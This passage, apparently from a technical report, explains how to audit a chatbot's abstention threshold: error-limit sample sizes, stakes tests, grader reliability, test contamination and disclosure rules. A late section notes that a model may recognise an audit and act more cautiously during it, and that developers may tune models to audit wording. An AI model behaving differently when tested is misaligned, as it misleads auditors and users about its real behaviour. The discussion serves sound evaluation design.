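| 0 | 59 | 656 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,034 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 1,378 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 1,700 | 63% |

An audit that allows no errors needs few answers, but it fails most models whose true error rate is 2%. The auditor also has to choose a row of the table before starting. An auditor who instead stopped at 59 answers if all were right, continued to 93 if not, and so on down the table would pass a model with a 5% error rate about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended risk.

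The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If 50 of the questions concern one drug, a single gap in the model's knowledge could make all 50 answers wrong, so the sample is much less informative than an independent sample of the same size. The result also applies only to the mix of questions the auditor drew from. To make the same claim separately for ten subjects, with a 5% overall risk that any subject passes wrongly, the auditor needs 104 error-free answers in each, or 1,040 altogether.

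Any audit report should give coverage, the share of questions the chatbot answers, alongside the error limit, because a chatbot can pass by declining almost everything. A conformal guarantee cannot replace this audit, since it usually limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones.

### Whether behavior responds to stakes

To test the second claim, the auditor asks the same questions at two or more levels of stakes. Suppose a model receives 200 questions at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and changes its decision on 20 of them. If the threshold had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of 15 or more changes from answering at 0.5 to abstaining at 0.9 would be about 2%. Finding 15 such changes would therefore be good evidence that the model responds in the right direction.

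The response can still be very weak despite such a result. With 15 changes in the right direction and 5 in the wrong one, coverage falls by only 5 percentage points, when a fall of 40 might be appropriate given the model's accuracy. The 5 reversals also fail the item-by-item check described earlier, though they may be random.

The auditor should describe the stakes in several ways, because a model can respond to one description and not another. When Moon gave the released OLMo 3 model penalties that implied thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, the model answered slightly more questions as the threshold rose (40%, 42% and 46%), when it should have answered fewer.

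Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty or a threshold, so an audit of a deployed chatbot also needs questions in which the context makes the stakes clear. For example, someone writing a quiz and a nurse about to give an injection could ask the same question about a maximum dose. If the chatbot's chance of being right is the same in both cases, it should be more willing to answer the quiz writer.

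### A test battery for one stable threshold

The third claim is subject to the identification problem, because a strict threshold combined with overconfidence can produce the same answers as a lower threshold with good calibration. An auditor can instead hope to measure an effective threshold, the real chance of being correct above which the model tends to answer.

Uncertainty about the threshold comes more from how the auditor measures *p*, which other predictors the fit includes, and whether the threshold stays the same when the setting changes than from sample size. If a model has a policy temperature of 20 points, like GPT-4o, and its measured confidence varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 20 points, a thousand questions would determine the threshold to within three or four points. Yet two fits to the same GPT-4o data gave thresholds of 56% and 77%.

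An auditor can use a set of tests to check whether a system applies a single confidence threshold. In each one, the auditor changes something that should not move the threshold.

| What the auditor changes | What one stable threshold predicts | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the rule | The same questions answered | A response to particular words |
| Subject | The same effective threshold in each subject | Extra caution about some topics, such as medicine |
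| Language | The same effective threshold, even if coverage changes | Caution learned mainly in one language |
| Answer format | The same decisions with multiple choice, short answers and different ways to abstain | Abstention caused by how the prompt offers it |
| Scale of all payoffs | No change when every payoff is ten times larger | Risk aversion, or a cautiousness coefficient that rises with the stakes |
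| Repeated samples | The same decision each time, unless *p* is close to *t* | Decisions made largely at random |

Some models would fail an audit that only paraphrased the threshold. Given Moon's two restatements of the 75% threshold, the released OLMo 3 answered 2% of the questions with the version that listed the points for each outcome and 93% with the "only answer if" version. No single threshold can describe both results unless the wording also changed the model's beliefs about its answers.

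To compare thresholds across subjects or languages, an auditor has to measure the model's accuracy and confidence in each one, as well as how often it abstains. A model that knows less in Swahili than in English should abstain more in Swahili with the same threshold. Even with these measurements, a difference in the effective threshold could come from overconfidence rather than caution.

Scaling the payoffs is the only part of the audit where the threshold could legitimately change. A developer who wants the system to require more confidence when stakes are high should claim a threshold for each level of stakes, and the auditor should test each one.

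A transition from abstaining to answering can look gradual because the model answers or abstains partly at random, or because the auditor's measure of *p* is poor. Sampling the model repeatedly on the same question helps to tell these apart. If it always answers or always abstains on each question, randomness can't explain the gradual transition.

In Moon's test with five replies to each of 100 questions, OLMo 3 was the least consistent of four released models. OLMo 2 was the most consistent, making the same decision every time on 82% of the questions, but it abstained on only about 5%, so its consistency may come from nearly always answering. With a penalty of 3, random sampling also lowered SmolLM3's average score from −0.52 to −0.94 points per question. An audit that switches off random sampling could therefore make a model look better than it is for users who receive sampled replies.

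Five replies to each of 100 questions are not 500 independent observations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology illustrates one way to handle such data, using results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. Its method, generalized linear mixed models, can separate differences between questions from differences between replies. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty in an AI model's performance more precisely than current techniques.

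### What the auditor needs access to

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can test the first two claims if they have an answer key. From the replies alone, they can also check whether decisions change with the wording, the format, the scale of the payoffs or repetition.

Estimating an effective threshold also requires a measure of *p*, which is hard to get from replies alone. Stated confidence is easy to collect but unreliable. The auditor could instead require the system to answer the same question many times and record how often the most common answer appears. If it appears about 70% of the time, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 samples per question. The auditor would still need to compare the share with actual accuracy on labelled questions before treating it as *p*.

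*NL-PAC* (2026) reports a similar sampling requirement for a different kind of audit, which measures how much unavoidable error ambiguous instructions cause. That audit would have needed about 877 sampled replies per input to certify any unavoidable error. The paper's main audit used the model's word (token) probabilities instead.

With token probabilities, an auditor needs far fewer queries to make the measurement. Moon used the probabilities of two option letters to measure a model's confidence that its answer was right, and how a stated chance of being right affected its decision. An auditor without access to token probabilities could estimate the same quantities by sampling the letters repeatedly.

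An auditor with access to the weights can test one fixed version of the model and alter its activations. This access does not reveal the threshold directly, since even by changing Gemma's activations, Kumaran and colleagues could not cleanly separate its confidence from its threshold.

The third claim is far easier to check when a program outside the model applies the threshold. The auditor can read the cutoff in the code and confirm from the logs that the program let through no answer scoring below it. The auditor still has to test whether the scores match how often the answers are right. Suppose the cutoff is 75%, and answers scoring just above it are right 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that more than 75% of such answers are right, the auditor would need to check about 440 of them.

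### Graders can change the result

Auditors must classify each reply before they can count errors and abstentions. A reply such as "Records from that period are incomplete, but several people may have held the post" can be hard to classify because it contains neither an answer nor the words "I don't know". Moon compared a language model that classified replies by their content with a simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" and matched answers against a list.

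| Measure | Language-model grader | Phrase-matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with checked labels on 240 random replies | 97% | 84% |
| Agreement with checked labels on 60 replies the two graded differently | 87% | 10% |
| Abstention rate of OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75 | 70% | 62% |
| Abstention rate of Tulu 3 at *t* = 0.75 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention rate of SmolLM3 at *t* = 0.75 | 10% | 0.1% |

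The program missed nearly all of Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's abstentions because these models rarely put them in the first sentence. A second language-model grader matched the first on 97.5% of abstention decisions.

Changing the grader reversed the results for two of the hypotheses that Moon had planned to test. The first was that models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold than when it is below. With the language-model grader, the difference averaged a small but detectable 6 percentage points. With the program as grader, it was −3 points, and the hypothesis failed.

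The second hypothesis was that models choose badly which answers to withhold. Moon compared each model's abstentions with those it would have made if it had declined the same number of questions based on its own advance judgment of whether it knew the answer. With the language-model grader, there was no evidence that the models withheld more correct answers than this rule would have. The program found enough abstentions to test only four of the 12 versions. Its results for those four supported the hypothesis, with the excess of withheld correct answers equal to 17% of all abstentions, compared with 0.2% for the same four under the language-model grader.

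Even a low rate of grading errors can affect whether a model appears to meet the 5% limit. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, a model that gets all 59 answers right has a 70% chance of having at least one marked wrong. An auditor should therefore check every apparent error by hand, along with a sample of the answers marked correct, since the grader could also accept wrong answers.

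Replies that hit a length limit raise a similar problem. About 11% of OLMo 3's replies hit the limit at *t* = 0.75. Its average score was −0.14 if those replies counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they counted as wrong.

It is better for an auditor to leave the prompt unchanged and check the grader against human judgments than to tell the model exactly how to abstain. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the two graders classified only 0.4% of replies differently on average, compared with about 9% without it. But the line also makes the models abstain far more, so the auditor would be reliably measuring different behavior. *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside evaluators, recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

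### Public questions, recognized tests and changing models

If the test questions are public, a developer may have trained the model on them, deliberately or not. The model will then answer them more accurately than it would answer comparable new questions, so the audit will understate its error rate. Moon found 86 test questions that overlapped with the models' published post-training data, and removing them changed none of the main conclusions. Moon did not check the much larger pretraining data.

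Private questions reduce this risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's new program tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text. The wording of the scoring rule should also be private, because a model trained on one wording, like Moon's OLMo 3, may behave differently with another.

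A model might also recognize an audit and become more cautious during it. A stated scoring rule makes the audit easy to recognize, because hardly anyone outside an exam specifies the penalty for a wrong answer. The auditor can mix test questions into ordinary conversations, without a scoring rule, and compare the abstention rate with the one from the audit. If the rates differ, the one from ordinary conversations is the one that matters to users.

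An accurate result goes out of date when the developer changes the model but keeps the product name. Even small technical changes can affect abstention. Storing OLMo 3's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, lowered its abstention rate by about 3 percentage points. An auditor could repeat part of the test regularly. With about 350 new questions each time, they would detect a rise in abstention from 30% to 40% in about four out of five comparisons. The contract could instead require the developer to announce every change, which would be cheaper but would depend on the developer's honesty.

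Developers may also tune a model to whatever the audit scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers already tune models to accuracy scores. If an audit scored only the error rate, the easiest way to pass would be to have the model decline more questions. If it scored only how the model responds to a stated threshold, a developer could train the model on the audit's usual wording. Auditors can make this harder by varying the wordings and thresholds between audits, and by reporting coverage, errors and responsiveness together.

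### What rules and system cards ask for

The main testing guidance published in 2026 includes no answering threshold and no request for developers to disclose one. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance mostly covers capabilities and leaves out tests of propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), such as reluctance to answer.

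NIST's work has a similar focus. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 that concentrates on measuring capabilities. Princeton researchers commented on the draft that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and urged NIST to make reliability an objective too. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a general method for organizations to design their own tests. A hospital could use it to test a threshold, but the announcement doesn't mention abstention. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a November draft on uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

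The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not disclosed the framework's metrics, so outsiders could not tell whether they included abstention.

In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network's guidance. These requirements for test quality would rule out some careless audits of a threshold, but they don't oblige a developer to have a threshold or publish it. A sector-specific rule or a technical standard might do so.

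Developers publish results that depend on the threshold. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic card, describes the net score as the key measure.

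A net score reveals little about the threshold, even though a calibrated model scores highest with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a calibrated model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, it scores 25 points per hundred questions. It answers 60 of them with a threshold of 0.4 and only 40 with a threshold of 0.6, but scores 24 either way. A developer could therefore change a model's caution substantially while barely changing its published score.

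For tests with stated scoring rules, Moon recommends reporting the abstention rate, how the model's decisions to answer or abstain change with the threshold, how its selection of questions to answer compares with other ways of selecting the same number, and how the grader identifies abstentions. A hospital would also need the model version, the exact prompts and the upper limit on the error rate for questions like its own. Developers could publish all of this without revealing weights or token probabilities.
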